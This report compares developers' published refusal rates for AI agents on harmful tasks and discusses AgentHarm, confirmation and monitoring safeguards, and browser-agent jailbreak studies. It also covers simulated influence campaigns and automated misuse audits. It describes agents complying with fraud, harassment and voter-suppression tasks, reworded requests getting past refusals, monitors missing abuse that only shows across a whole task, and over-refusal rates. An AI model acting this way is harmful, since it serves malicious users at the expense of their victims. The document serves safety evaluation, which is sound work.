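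Opus 5 matched that 93.75 percent in July 2026. General reluctance is a less likely explanation here, because Opus 5 helped with almost every permitted coding request. Anthropic kept the 112 tasks unchanged from the Sonnet 5 card, and the four models that appear in both cards have the same rates to the hundredth of a point. By contrast, Opus 4.8's refusal rate on malicious coding requests is 95.24 percent in the Sonnet 5 card and 89.42 percent in the Opus 5 card. The comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 on the 112 tasks is therefore one of the cleanest in the series. Assuming 224 attempts for each, Opus 4.8 failed 41 times and Opus 5 failed 14 times.

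The gains came mainly from tasks that involved compiling information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. Of the four models in the July table, Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate for coding and the highest for computer use, so the models again rank differently on the two tests.

### The October 2026 results

In its October 2026 summary, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 87.5 percent of the 112 tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 82.6 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 79.5 percent each. The rate for Opus 5.5 is about 14 points below the July figure for Opus 5. The comparison may not be exact, since the reported rate for Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.32 percent in November 2025 to 58.9 percent in the October summary.

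In the October figures, Haiku 5.5 clearly improved on Haiku 4.5, failing about 20 of every 112 tasks compared with about 46. Haiku 5.5's three-point lead over the larger Opus and Sonnet models amounts to three or four tasks and could easily be chance.

A rate of 79.5 percent means Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each failed on about 23 of 112 tasks. Anthropic's summary doesn't break these failures down by area, so they could be mostly deceptive marketing or could include stalking and extortion. The breakdown matters more for Opus 5.5 than for older models, since a stronger agent is more likely to complete the tasks it starts. The rate was also measured without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, and Anthropic has published no rate for these tasks with safeguards on. It did publish such rates for several models on coding tasks, and they were much higher.

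Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of Mythos 5.1, should also refuse close to 87.5 percent of these tasks. On the October figures, a customer who wanted the Anthropic model least likely to help with this kind of abuse would choose Fable 5.1 over the newer Opus 5.5.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI reported in January 2025 that Operator refused 97 percent of the tasks in an internal set on agentic harms, such as illicit activity and the purchase of illicit items. In three representative categories, it refused 97 percent of tasks involving illicit activities, 97 percent involving prohibited financial activities (transactions in regulated goods), and 100 percent involving searches for sensitive personal data. In the published example, a user asks Operator to order chemicals to a home address, and it declines because the substances are regulated.

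OpenAI presents the 97 percent figure as a result for the trained model and lists blocked websites and later monitoring as separate layers, so the figure appears to exclude them. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks.

"Refused" may also be too strong a word. OpenAI's text uses it, but the table's metric for the three categories is the broader "not_unsafe". The difference could matter a lot for a weak agent, which may fail at a harmful task without refusing it. In OpenAI's capability tests, Operator often failed tasks because it misread long strings on the screen, such as wallet addresses. If it had failed to complete an illegal purchase for the same reason, the grader might have counted the run as safe. A more capable model would no longer be stopped by such errors.

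The next version of Operator partly tested that worry. On May 23, OpenAI (2025) published an addendum on replacing the GPT-4o model behind Operator with one built on o3, a newer reasoning model. OpenAI trained the new model on the same data about harmful agentic tasks and ran the same evaluations, and it scored 100 percent in all three categories. If much of the earlier score had come from clumsiness, one would expect a better model to score lower unless it had also become more willing to refuse.

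The o3 version also refused fewer permitted requests. OpenAI reported an over-refusal rate of 13 percent, down from 30 percent for the GPT-4o version. OpenAI had tuned Operator to be cautious at launch, and acknowledged in the January card that it over-refused substantially more than GPT-4o did. Because the o3 version improved on both harmful and permitted requests, a change in caution alone can't explain the results. Developers who built their own agents through OpenAI's API didn't get this improvement at the time, because the API version stayed on GPT-4o.

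A perfect score also means that the test can no longer measure progress, and the test may be easy. OpenAI's rules for Operator prohibit scams, spam, impersonation and manipulation, but none of the three published categories covers them separately. Some of these tasks may fall under illicit activities, which include non-violent wrongdoing. Still, much of Anthropic's test consists of this kind of deception, and no Anthropic model has refused more than 94 percent of the test. The scores of 100 and 94 percent therefore don't show that OpenAI's agent was safer.

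For ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI changed the categories again:

- The agent correctly refused 98.5 percent of tasks that invaded someone's privacy.
- It refused 97.0 percent of disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling.
- It refused 89.0 percent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. On this test the GPT-4o version of Operator scored 92 percent and the o3 version 98 percent.
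- It passed all ten manual tests in which a user wanted a high-stakes decision about housing, employment or credit based on highly sensitive personal data.

Of the tasks here, only the high-stakes financial ones include a comparison with older products. The newer agent did worse, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. Most such transfers are legitimate, so the 11 percent result is less alarming than it would be for stalking, for example. But it shows that a new agent can be less reliable at following a rule that its predecessor almost always followed.

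Passing ten out of ten tests is limited evidence that an agent reliably refuses, because an agent that failed one time in ten would still pass all ten about 35 percent of the time.

The ChatGPT agent system card gives no separate score for illicit activities in its product-specific tests. OpenAI explains that its standard chat evaluations already cover many harmful tasks, but a chat evaluation can't show whether the agent would stop partway through an illegal purchase. The card also gives no over-refusal rate for these tasks, so it can't show whether the balance between refusing harmful tasks and over-refusing, which looked favorable for the o3 version of Operator, held for ChatGPT agent. The human red teaming focused on biological risk and prompt injection, so testing for ordinary fraud and harassment by the user was largely automated.

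### Protections other than refusal

OpenAI's system cards describe several protections that may still prevent harm when the model fails to refuse. These protections differ greatly in how well they work against a malicious user.

The best-measured safeguard is confirmation, where the agent asks for the user's approval before it sends an email or completes a purchase. OpenAI tested confirmation on 607 tasks in 20 categories and found that Operator asked in 92 percent of the cases that required it. The rate was 94 percent for the o3 version and 91 percent for ChatGPT agent, although OpenAI considers the last figure an underestimate. ChatGPT agent asked in 100 percent of tests that involved completing a financial transaction.

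These figures provide almost no information about misuse. Confirmation protects an honest user from a mistaken purchase or a hijacked agent, but a fraudster who has told the agent to send a fraudulent email will approve it. OpenAI seems to agree, since the table of risks in the o3 addendum lists confirmations under prompt injection and model mistakes but not under harmful tasks.

Watch mode partly hinders misuse by stopping the agent on sensitive sites, such as email, when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. OpenAI introduced it to catch mistakes, and by July also listed it as a protection against harmful requests. A malicious user can still stay at the keyboard, but having to spend time on each task removes much of the benefit of automating spam or harassment. Rate limits, which OpenAI added to its list for the o3 version, are similarly meant to deter or prevent abuse at scale.

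OpenAI prevents both Operator and ChatGPT agent from visiting certain sites that it associates with harmful or illicit activity. These blocks don't depend on the user's good faith, and could stop a purchase on a known illegal marketplace even if the model had agreed to it. They can't stop abuse on ordinary sites, such as review platforms, dating apps or webmail services.

At launch, OpenAI also limited ChatGPT agent's terminal to certain internet requests, such as downloading images and some public datasets. OpenAI describes this as a defense against prompt injection, but it should also prevent a user from attacking a website through the terminal.

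Monitoring is the last safeguard. OpenAI uses automated and human review to find abuse and then acts against the user, and Anthropic can likewise restrict or ban accounts. This may deter people who value their accounts, but it often can't undo the harm. An extortion email, for example, has already arrived by the time anyone reviews the session.

OpenAI published no success rate against misuse for blocked sites, watch mode or monitoring, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many harmful tasks get past all the protections combined. If an agent refuses 97 percent of harmful tasks, for example, 1.5 percent get through when the other protections stop half of the rest, and 2.7 percent when they stop a tenth. The missing rates don't reflect a general inability to test such systems, since OpenAI did measure its prompt-injection monitor, which caught 99 percent of 77 attempts in January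 2025.

OpenAI also counts some refusals as protection against the agent's own errors. In January 2025 it trained Operator to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, and Operator did so in 94 percent of cases in a synthetic test set. This rule also blocks some misuse, because someone who has broken into another person's bank account can't use the agent to empty it if the agent refuses all transfers. But the 94 percent shouldn't be combined with the 97 percent for harmful tasks, because it measures compliance with a product rule that mostly affects honest customers.

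### Gemini 2.5 Computer Use

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use lists intentional misuse as one of three risks the company focused on, but it reports no test results for misuse, neither an absolute refusal rate nor a change from an earlier model. The card's only scores measure capability, such as 69.0 percent on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks.

Google DeepMind relied on the ethics and safety evaluations for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the general model from which it built the computer-use model. It also ran evaluations and red teaming during development but published no figures. The computer-use model received further training in controlling interfaces, which could have made it more or less willing to carry out harmful requests. Evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro can't detect such a change. By contrast, OpenAI tested the Operator version of o3 separately on harmful agentic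 tasks, as described in its o3 addendum.

According to the card, Google DeepMind trained the model to recognize high-stakes actions, such as purchases, downloads and messages, and to ask for confirmation when the developer's instructions require it. A separate system monitors the model's actions, prevents high-risk ones that Google's policies prohibit, requires confirmation for others, and blocks sites with known illegal or dangerous content. Google's terms also forbid developers from bypassing a required confirmation.

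The part that prevents prohibited actions could be the most useful of these against a malicious user, because it checks what the agent is about to do and doesn't rely on the user's cooperation. If an innocent-sounding explanation got the model to comply, the monitor could still block the resulting action. But a single click rarely shows its purpose. Copying a username from a forum looks the same whether the user is doing research or targeting people with a gambling problem, so a monitor that judges actions one at a time may miss abuse that is apparent only from the whole task. Google DeepMind published no figures for how often the monitor catches harmful actions or interrupts legitimate ones.

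### Results by developer

The following table collects the published results. Rates from different developers come from different tasks and rules, so they don't rank the companies.

| Published | Developer | Task set | Refusal rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Computer-use scenarios for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | Not published |
| Nov. 2025 | Anthropic | 112 tasks | Opus 4.5 88.39%, Sonnet 4.5 83.03%, Haiku 4.5 72.32%, Opus 4.1 66.96% | Not published |
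| Feb. 2026 | Anthropic | 112 tasks, with and without thinking | Opus 4.5 88.39%, Opus 4.6 88.34%, Sonnet 4.5 86.08%, Haiku 4.5 77.68% | Not published |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic | 112 tasks, average of both modes except Mythos | Mythos Preview 93.75%, Mythos 5 85.71%, Sonnet 4.6 84.82%, Sonnet 5 84.68%, Opus 4.8 81.70% | Not published |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Same | Opus 5 93.75%, other models unchanged | Not published |
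| Oct. 2026 | Anthropic | 112 tasks | Mythos 5.1 87.5%, Haiku 5.5 82.6%, Opus 5.5 79.5%, Sonnet 5.5 79.5%, Haiku 4.5 58.9% | Not in the summary |
| Jan. 2025 | OpenAI | Agentic harms, Operator (GPT-4o) | 97% overall; illicit activities 97%, regulated goods 97%, personal data 100% | 30%, published in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | Same three categories, Operator (o3) | 100% in each | 13% |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Product rules, ChatGPT agent | Privacy 98.5%, disallowed financial tasks 97.0%, high-stakes financial tasks 89.0% | Not published |
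| Oct. 2025 | Google DeepMind | None reported for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Not published | Not published |

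## Whether agents refuse less than chatbots

Developers usually report higher refusal rates for single chat requests than for agentic tasks. The gap is widest at xAI, which reported in April 2026 that Grok 4.20 answered 0 percent of harmful chat requests and 30 percent of harmful agentic tasks. These published rates don't show whether having tools makes a model less likely to refuse, because the chat and agentic tests nearly always contain different requests. Experiments that gave a model the same request in both forms found far fewer refusals from the agent, but they used models from 2024. The evidence for newer models is limited and mixed.

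### How AgentHarm works

xAI's agentic rates come from AgentHarm, a public benchmark that Andriushchenko, Souly, Dziemian and colleagues introduced in *AgentHarm* (2024) because most research on misuse had treated models as chatbots. It has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime, harassment, disinformation, drugs, hate and copyright. Each task comes in four wordings, for 440 prompts in total. The wordings differ in how detailed the instructions are and in whether they hint at which tools to use.

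Suppose that in a harassment task, an agent is told to find out where someone works and send that person's manager a false accusation. To do this, the agent has to call a search tool, read the result, write the message, and call an email tool with the right address. Both tools are simulated and return prepared results, so nobody receives the email.

Each task has its own grading rubric, which gives partial credit for the steps. In the invented example, the agent might earn credit for running the correct search, writing a message that makes the accusation, and sending it to the right person. Ordinary code checks most of these points, and a language model judges things like the message's content. A language model also decides, separately, whether the agent refused. AgentHarm therefore produces a refusal rate and an average score for how much of the harmful work the agent completed.

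In the original results, with no attack, GPT-4o refused about 49 percent of the tasks and earned about 48 percent of the available credit. Mistral Large 2 refused about 1 percent and earned about 82 percent. It missed the remaining credit mostly because it failed steps, not because it refused.

If an evaluation reported only completion scores, a model that tried a harmful task and failed would look as safe as one that refused. Reporting only refusal rates would make an agent that agreed but called the wrong tool look as dangerous as one that finished the task, and might count an agent as safe even if it did most of the work before refusing. Harmless versions of the tasks help separate inability from refusal, since they show how much a model can do when it has no reason to refuse.

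### xAI's results with AgentHarm

xAI first reported an AgentHarm result in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on August 20. (The card came late: Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, had noted its absence in July.) xAI published rates only for the tasks without attacks, although it described the benchmark as covering both conditions.

The chat test in the same card consists of thousands of requests that show clear intent to commit a serious crime. xAI translated them into several languages and had another model judge whether Grok refused. The next four cards use the same two tests, so the results are easy to line up:

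| Card | Model | Harmful chat requests answered | AgentHarm tasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 20, 2025 | Grok 4 (API) | 0% | 14% |
| Aug. 26, 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 0% | 17% |
| Sept. 19, 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 0% | 8% |
| Sept. 19, 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 0% | 10% |
| Nov. 17, 2025 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | 7% | 14% |
| Nov. 17, 2025 | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 5% | 4% |
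| Apr. 7, 2026 | Grok 4.20, single-agent mode | 0% | 30% |

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) lists the model's AgentHarm rate as 17.0 and its chat rates as 0.00, without units. The 17.0 must be a percentage, because a rate written as a fraction can't exceed 1. The card also uses a percentage for the model's dishonesty rate on another benchmark. It gives that rate as 71.9 and describes it as higher than Grok 4's, which xAI had printed as 0.43, and the comparison makes sense only if 71.9 means 0.719. Whether the chat figure of 0.00 is a fraction or a percentage, the model answered fewer than 1 in 200 requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also mixes the two notations, with fractions for refusals and percentages for most of the capability tests.

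The first four zeros in the chat column came from tests that xAI had mistakenly restricted to English prompts through a settings error, according to its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Grok 4.1 was the first model xAI scored on all six languages, and its answer rate was 7 percent with thinking and 5 percent without. If English made up a sixth of the prompts and Grok 4.1 Thinking still refused nearly all of those, it answered about 8 percent of the others. So part of the near-perfect chat record of 2025 reflects an easier test than the one xAI meant to run. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) again reports a chat rate of 0.00, this time on a dataset that xAI describes as multilingual.

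Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking is an exception to the general pattern in the table. It answered 4 percent of agentic tasks and 5 percent of chat requests, so in this configuration the agent refused at least as reliably as the chatbot.

The effect of reasoning is also inconsistent. According to xAI's Grok 4 card, the model refuses far more harmful requests because it reasons explicitly over the refusal policy in its system prompt. Reasoning did lower the answer rate on agentic tasks slightly in Grok 4 Fast, from 10 to 8 percent, as that explanation would predict. But in Grok 4.1, the thinking version answered 14 percent of the tasks and the non-thinking version only 4 percent. The difference in Grok 4 Fast is small enough to be noise, but the one in Grok 4.1 probably isn't, since it would amount to about 15 tasks against 4 if xAI ran each of the 110 tasks once.

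The difference between Grok 4.1's AgentHarm scores with and without reasoning may, however, reflect ability rather than willingness. xAI calls its AgentHarm figure an "answer rate", and later a "violation rate", but describes the benchmark as measuring the rate at which models complete malicious tasks. If the figure is the share of tasks that the model didn't refuse, Grok 4.1 became more compliant when it reasoned. If it is the completion score, the model may have been better at multi-step work when it reasoned, and the version without reasoning may have tried and failed. xAI published only one of the two numbers that AgentHarm reports to distinguish these cases.

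The same doubt applies to Grok 4.20, whose AgentHarm rate of 30 percent is the highest in the series and about twice that of Grok 4.1 Thinking. Random variation is unlikely to explain a rise of that size, though greater capability could account for some of it. In the cards for both models, xAI wrote that the model "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm and that it would explore further protections such as real-time monitoring. xAI published chat refusal rates for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode but no AgentHarm rate.

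At least some of these rates already include protections. All evaluations of Grok Code Fast 1 used the fixed safety text that xAI puts in front of every conversation, so a customer was likely to see a rate close to the 17 percent unless monitoring or an account ban intervened. xAI also tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt. Anthropic's refusal rates for computer use, however, exclude the extra safeguards in its products.

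### What replaced AgentHarm at xAI

AgentHarm is absent from the next two cards, xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 (July 14) and xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 (August 12, revised August 17). They therefore don't show whether the newer models did better or worse than Grok 4.20's 30 percent rate.

The closest substitute is HackerBench, an internal set of hacking tasks that require the model to chain several skills together. It also includes harmful and borderline requests that the model should refuse, as well as benign ones. With standard safeguards on, Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8 percent of the requests it should have refused and Grok 4.6 with 6.9 percent, and neither refused any benign requests. Their compliance rates on the general chat test were 1.1 and 0.93 percent, about a seventh as high. Grok 4.20 also complied more often on AgentHarm than on the chat test, by a wider margin.

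HackerBench covers only cybersecurity, so xAI no longer publishes how often a Grok agent agrees to commit fraud or harassment. It is also unclear how serious the failures are. xAI labeled the 7.8 percent "harmful compliance" in July, but in August it labeled the same figure "harmful/dual-use compliance" and described the new 6.9 percent as the share of dual-use requests. Helping with a dual-use request is less worrying than helping someone who has announced a crime, and the single percentage doesn't separate the two.

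xAI also ran HackerBench on its competitors' models, with the safeguards their developers supply. Claude Opus 4.8 complied with 22.8 percent of the requests that it should have refused, GPT-5.5 with 25.0 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7 percent. These are useful as rare agentic figures for recent OpenAI models, but xAI wrote the tasks and decided which ones a model should refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI may draw that line elsewhere, so their models may count as failing when they did what their own developers intended.

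The remaining test, the general refusal test, is poorly suited to the products because xAI built it from prompts that resemble consumer chat. At launch, Grok 4.5 was available through xAI's API, two coding tools and a set of office add-ins, and xAI planned to bring it to its consumer apps later. xAI stated that the results "also apply to Grok Build", its coding agent for the terminal. It may have run the prompts through Grok Build, which would still be a chat test, or it may have only assumed that chat results carry over to agents, which the AgentHarm results had left open.

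### The same gap at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's models also appear to refuse less as agents than as chatbots. In the company's 2025 system cards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each responded harmlessly to more than 99 percent of single chat requests that violated Anthropic's policy, but refused only 83 and 88 percent of harmful computer-use tasks, respectively. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that even Claude Opus 5 helped with or failed to refuse about one in nine malicious coding runs.

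But the gap nearly disappears on another of Anthropic's agentic tests, a set of 150 clearly prohibited coding requests. Sonnet 4.5, with coding tools and no extra safeguards, scored less than a percentage point below its chat rate. Also without extra safeguards, it refused only 52 percent of the covert requests in Claude Code, 46 points lower than on the clearly prohibited ones. How openly a request showed its purpose therefore made a much larger difference than the move from chat to agent did on openly harmful requests.

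OpenAI's results give even less support to a general gap between agents and chatbots. In 2025, its models scored close to 100 percent on most chat tests and most agentic tests. The lowest agentic rate was ChatGPT agent's 89 percent on high-stakes financial tasks. That rate has no real counterpart in chat, because a chatbot can't make a bank transfer and breaks no rule by explaining how to make one.

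The way OpenAI organizes its tests also makes a direct comparison difficult. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) includes chat-style "disallowed content" in the baseline tests of the model, but gives "harmful tasks" its own section among the risks specific to a coding agent. This makes sense if the purpose is to cover each kind of misuse where it is most likely, but it is of little help in finding out what changes when a model gets tools, since that requires testing the same request in both chat and agent settings.

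### How different tasks can create a gap

The gap could appear even if tools had no effect. Suppose a model refuses 99.5 percent of openly harmful requests and 60 percent of ambiguous ones, with or without tools. Its refusal rate would be 99.5 percent on a chat test made up entirely of openly harmful requests, and about 88 percent on an agentic test in which three tasks in ten are ambiguous and the rest are openly harmful. The difference of nearly 12 points would come entirely from the choice of tasks.

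Agentic test sets tend to be more ambiguous than chat test sets. A request may be harmful only because of its purpose, which the user may mention in passing, as in Anthropic's gambling-forum example. Chat tests more often include requests that are objectionable in themselves, such as asking for instructions for making a weapon.

That argument works less well for AgentHarm, whose tasks are explicitly malicious, and a mismatch between the benchmark and the developer's policy may matter more. xAI built its chat test from its own rules, and the Grok Code Fast 1 card lists the prohibited activities: sexual exploitation of children, violence, weapons, the most restricted drugs, hacking, attacks on infrastructure, social engineering and a few others. AgentHarm also covers disinformation, hate speech and copyright violations, which are not on the list. xAI also wrote that its safety training teaches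 this model to answer every query that doesn't express clear intent to engage in a specified prohibited activity.

So when Grok helps with one of these tasks, it may be following its policy. If AgentHarm's 11 categories were about equal in size, each would make up 9 percent of the tasks. A model that refused everything except two categories its developer permits would then have an answer rate of 18 percent, which is higher than every xAI result except Grok 4.20's. xAI didn't publish the rates by category, which would show whether this happened. The explanation matters for the fix, though it may make no difference to someone who receives the disinformation. A developer has to change the rules if they leave out a category, or the training if the model stops following them when it has tools.

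Familiarity with the test may also contribute. xAI has tested its models on the same kind of chat requests since Grok 4, and it trains them on harmful and harmless queries so that they can better tell the two apart. A model can become very good at refusing the kinds of requests it is trained on most, which for years were single chat messages.

The choice of tasks can produce opposite results even within one field. In its Grok 4.5 card, xAI reported that Opus 4.8 and other Anthropic models refused to reproduce any of the software vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a public test of hacking skill. On HackerBench, in the same card, Opus 4.8 complied with 22.8 percent of the requests that xAI thought it should refuse. Both are agentic cybersecurity tests, and CyberGym, which uses known vulnerabilities, is arguably closer to defenders' everyday work.

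None of this shows that agents refuse as well as chatbots do. It means that comparing two unrelated averages can't answer the question.

### The same request in both forms

A better experiment keeps the request fixed and changes only whether the model has tools. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2024) does this with 100 harmful behaviors that a person could carry out through a web browser, some new and some from existing chatbot benchmarks. It compares how models respond as chatbots and as browser agents working on real and imitation websites.

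The models generally refused these requests as chatbots, but agents built on the same models often tried to carry them out. Attacks developed for chatbots also worked on the agents. When people rewrote the requests to get past refusals, the agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 behaviors, and the one based on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, attempted 63. The results with rewritten requests measure resistance to attack, so the comparison without attacks is the relevant one for ordinary refusal.

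Chiang, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*. In their tests, a web agent went along with malicious commands in close to half of the cases, while the same model refused all of them as a chatbot. They examined the agent's components separately to find out which ones weakened refusal, and identified three:

- The agent's software placed the user's goal in the system prompt. Models learn to give those instructions more authority than a user's message, so a harmful goal may look as if it came from the developer.
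- The agent produced its work as a series of actions, and the model had to decide on the next click instead of on the request as a whole.
- The agent observed web pages as it went along. The harmful request then made up a shrinking part of what the model was reading.

The first of these has little to do with tools themselves. A developer could test it by moving the user's goal into an ordinary user message and changing nothing else. If the refusals returned, the problem would be the agent's design. The other two are harder to remove, since an agent that neither acts in steps nor reads its surroundings is a chatbot.

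Another possible explanation is that developers had taught the models of 2024 to refuse mainly in conversation, and a refusal learned there might not extend to a setting where the expected output is a command. Operator's refusal rate of 97 percent fits this account, because OpenAI had trained the GPT-4o model behind it on harmful agentic tasks. Kumar and colleagues found that agents outsiders had built on GPT-4o, without such training, were far more compliant. The two sets of tasks differ, and OpenAI graded its own product, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that a gap measured in 2024 is weak evidence about a model whose developer has since trained it for agentic work.

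The experiments themselves are also open to objection, because the same request can lead to different amounts of harm from a chatbot and an agent. If a user asks for a threatening letter, a chatbot does the harm by writing it, but an agent might open a mail program, start a draft and get no further. Kumar and colleagues counted what agents attempted, which may fall well short of completed harm. Conversely, some chat answers that count as compliance are advice too vague to help anyone. A fair comparison would grade both by how much usable harm they produced, as AgentHarm does for agents.

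A second difficulty is that a model given tools usually gets different instructions as well. In agent software, the instructions are to complete the task using a listed set of actions and a strict output format. If the format has no action for "decline", even a model that identifies the harm may output a click. Chatbots also have standing instructions, some of which encourage refusal. The experiments measured real differences between agents and chatbots as people build them, which is what a buyer needs to know, but the whole difference can't be attributed to the tools.

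### Evidence on newer models

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models. They gave the models 104 malicious tasks on a computer and used software to check whether the harm had occurred, for example whether the firewall was off. Without any jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on about 90 percent of the tasks. The same models reliably refused familiar malicious requests when used as chatbots.

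The study replicates the broad finding on newer models, but it does not use the matched design. Its chat requests were like asking how to make a bomb, while its agent tasks were like turning off a firewall, which administrators often do for good reasons. A model that distinguished perfectly between the two kinds of request could refuse the bomb request and still turn off the firewall. Whatever the cause, the study does show that a strong chat record offers little assurance about an agent.

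For 2026 models, xAI's Grok 4.20 card comes closest to comparing chat and agentic settings by one method. It reports an automated audit, in which a second model constructs scenarios from handwritten starting points and pressures the tested model to misbehave. One part of the audit measured cooperation with misuse separately in chat and agentic settings. The following table shows these results beside those of the two fixed tests. For Grok 4.1, the fixed tests have separate rates with and without thinking, and xAI didn't specify which version it audited.

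| Share of cases in which the model helped | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chat test | 0% | 7% / 5% | 0% |
| AgentHarm | 14% | 14% / 4% | 30% |
| Audit, chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Audit, agentic | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Audit, system prompt encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |

In the audit, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 cooperated with misuse less often as agents than as chatbots. Only Grok 4.20 cooperated more often as an agent, by four points. xAI didn't give the number of scenarios, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, and it doesn't appear to have used identical requests in the two settings. Still, if having tools reliably made models refuse less, all three should have cooperated more often as agents.

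Grok 4 answered 0 percent of the requests in the fixed chat test but cooperated in 19 percent of the audit's chat scenarios. The near-perfect refusal rate in chat thus seems specific to tests in which the user states a criminal purpose in one message. When another model developed the scenario and applied pressure, the chatbot failed about as often as the agent. Much of the apparent difference between chatbots and agents may arise because agentic tests contain more long, developed requests and fewer short, blunt ones.

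The two agentic measures of compliance also show opposite trends. Within five months, from xAI's Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20, the AgentHarm rate rose from 14 percent or less to 30 percent, while the audit's agentic rate fell from 24 to 18 percent. The card discusses each result separately and doesn't explain the difference. Grok 4.20 may have become better at resisting gradual pressure but also more capable of finishing AgentHarm's plainly worded tasks, which would raise a completion score.

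The last row of the table may be the most informative about agents. xAI repeated the audit with system prompts that encouraged misuse, and Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32 percent of cases, up from 20 percent for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes the increase to the newer model following system prompts better in general. Chiang and colleagues also found that models were more likely to comply with a harmful goal when it was in the system prompt. Users of a consumer chatbot can't change the system prompt, which the developer writes, but someone who builds an agent through an API writes their own. A model that follows system prompts more faithfully is therefore also more useful to a malicious builder.

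## Simulated influence campaigns and automated audits

Anthropic runs two longer tests to measure what a refusal rate on fixed requests misses. The first measures how much a malicious user would gain if the model failed to refuse, by having a version of the model with reduced harmlessness training run a covert political campaign on simulated social media. The second, an automated audit, measures how the model behaves when the user keeps pushing. One model plays the user in thousands of invented situations, and another scores the responses. The audit in the Opus 5 card found that Claude Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested, yet in the same card Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate on malicious coding requests. The two measures seem to conflict only on coding, where the audit is less reliable than the refusal rate.

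### A covert campaign on simulated social media

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to manipulate public opinion, for example through fake personas. Chatbots can already write the posts. An agent might also obtain accounts, replace the ones that platforms ban, and adjust the campaign as results come in, which is much of the remaining work.

Anthropic first tested models on simulated influence campaigns before launching Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The model has to run a multi-week campaign on several simulated platforms, using tools to create or acquire accounts, post, and track metrics. The platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can post. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outside summary of the evaluation's first version, also mentions counter-engagement as an obstacle.

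In one of the two scenarios, the model has to fake a grassroots movement that depresses turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it has to find divisions between demographic groups in a country and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each group.

For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic kept the scenarios but made the environment more demanding. The model now has to find phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts. It can read replies to its posts, and the operator may change the campaign's objective partway through. Three difficulty tiers vary the number of personas, the platforms and the length of the campaign, whereas the earlier version varied how much the platforms obstructed the model.

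Each scenario runs eight times at each tier, up from three. Anthropic grades the runs against a rubric worth 32 points and reports the median at the hardest tier. Anthropic used the same method for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026:

| Helpful-only version of | Published | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
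| Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Sept. 2026 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Higher scores are worse because they mean more help for a malicious user. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 each have the highest score in one scenario, and Anthropic calls their results comparable. The table doesn't show the spread, so a difference of two points between models could be chance. The median also doesn't show how the best of the eight runs scored, which matters to an operator who can cheaply start several campaigns and abandon the ones that fail.

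### What a helpful-only score measures

The scores come from helpful-only models because a fully trained model that refused at the start would score close to zero, and the developer would learn nothing about what it could do if someone got past the refusal. The 23.5 points for Opus 5 are therefore closer to an estimate of what the model could do for someone who jailbroke or stole it than of what it would do for an ordinary customer.

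That estimate could be too low or too high. A model whose harmlessness training was reduced but not removed may still be reluctant, which would make it look less capable than it is. A skilled human operator could also do the steps that the model handles badly. But a jailbroken model may be harder to use than a helpful-only one, because it can start refusing again at any point in a weeks-long campaign.

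Anthropic reports that the fully trained versions refused to engage with the tasks, which clearly violate its Usage Policy, but it gives neither a refusal rate nor the number of attempts. In April, Anthropic had written that its latest models "refused nearly every task" with training and safeguards in place, again without a count. The models may therefore have complied with some tasks, and even one failure on a task this large would be worth describing. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks.

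Both scenarios also state the harmful aim, so refusing them is fairly easy. A careful operator would hide the aim or ask for the personas, messages and posting schedule separately. Anthropic's election tests give some idea of how much these tactics could help, although they take place in chat without the social media tools. Opus 5 declined all 300 prohibited requests that were each sent as a single message. Anthropic also ran 120 conversations, covering 12 scenarios, in which a simulated user gradually escalated, and the model responded appropriately in 91 percent of them.

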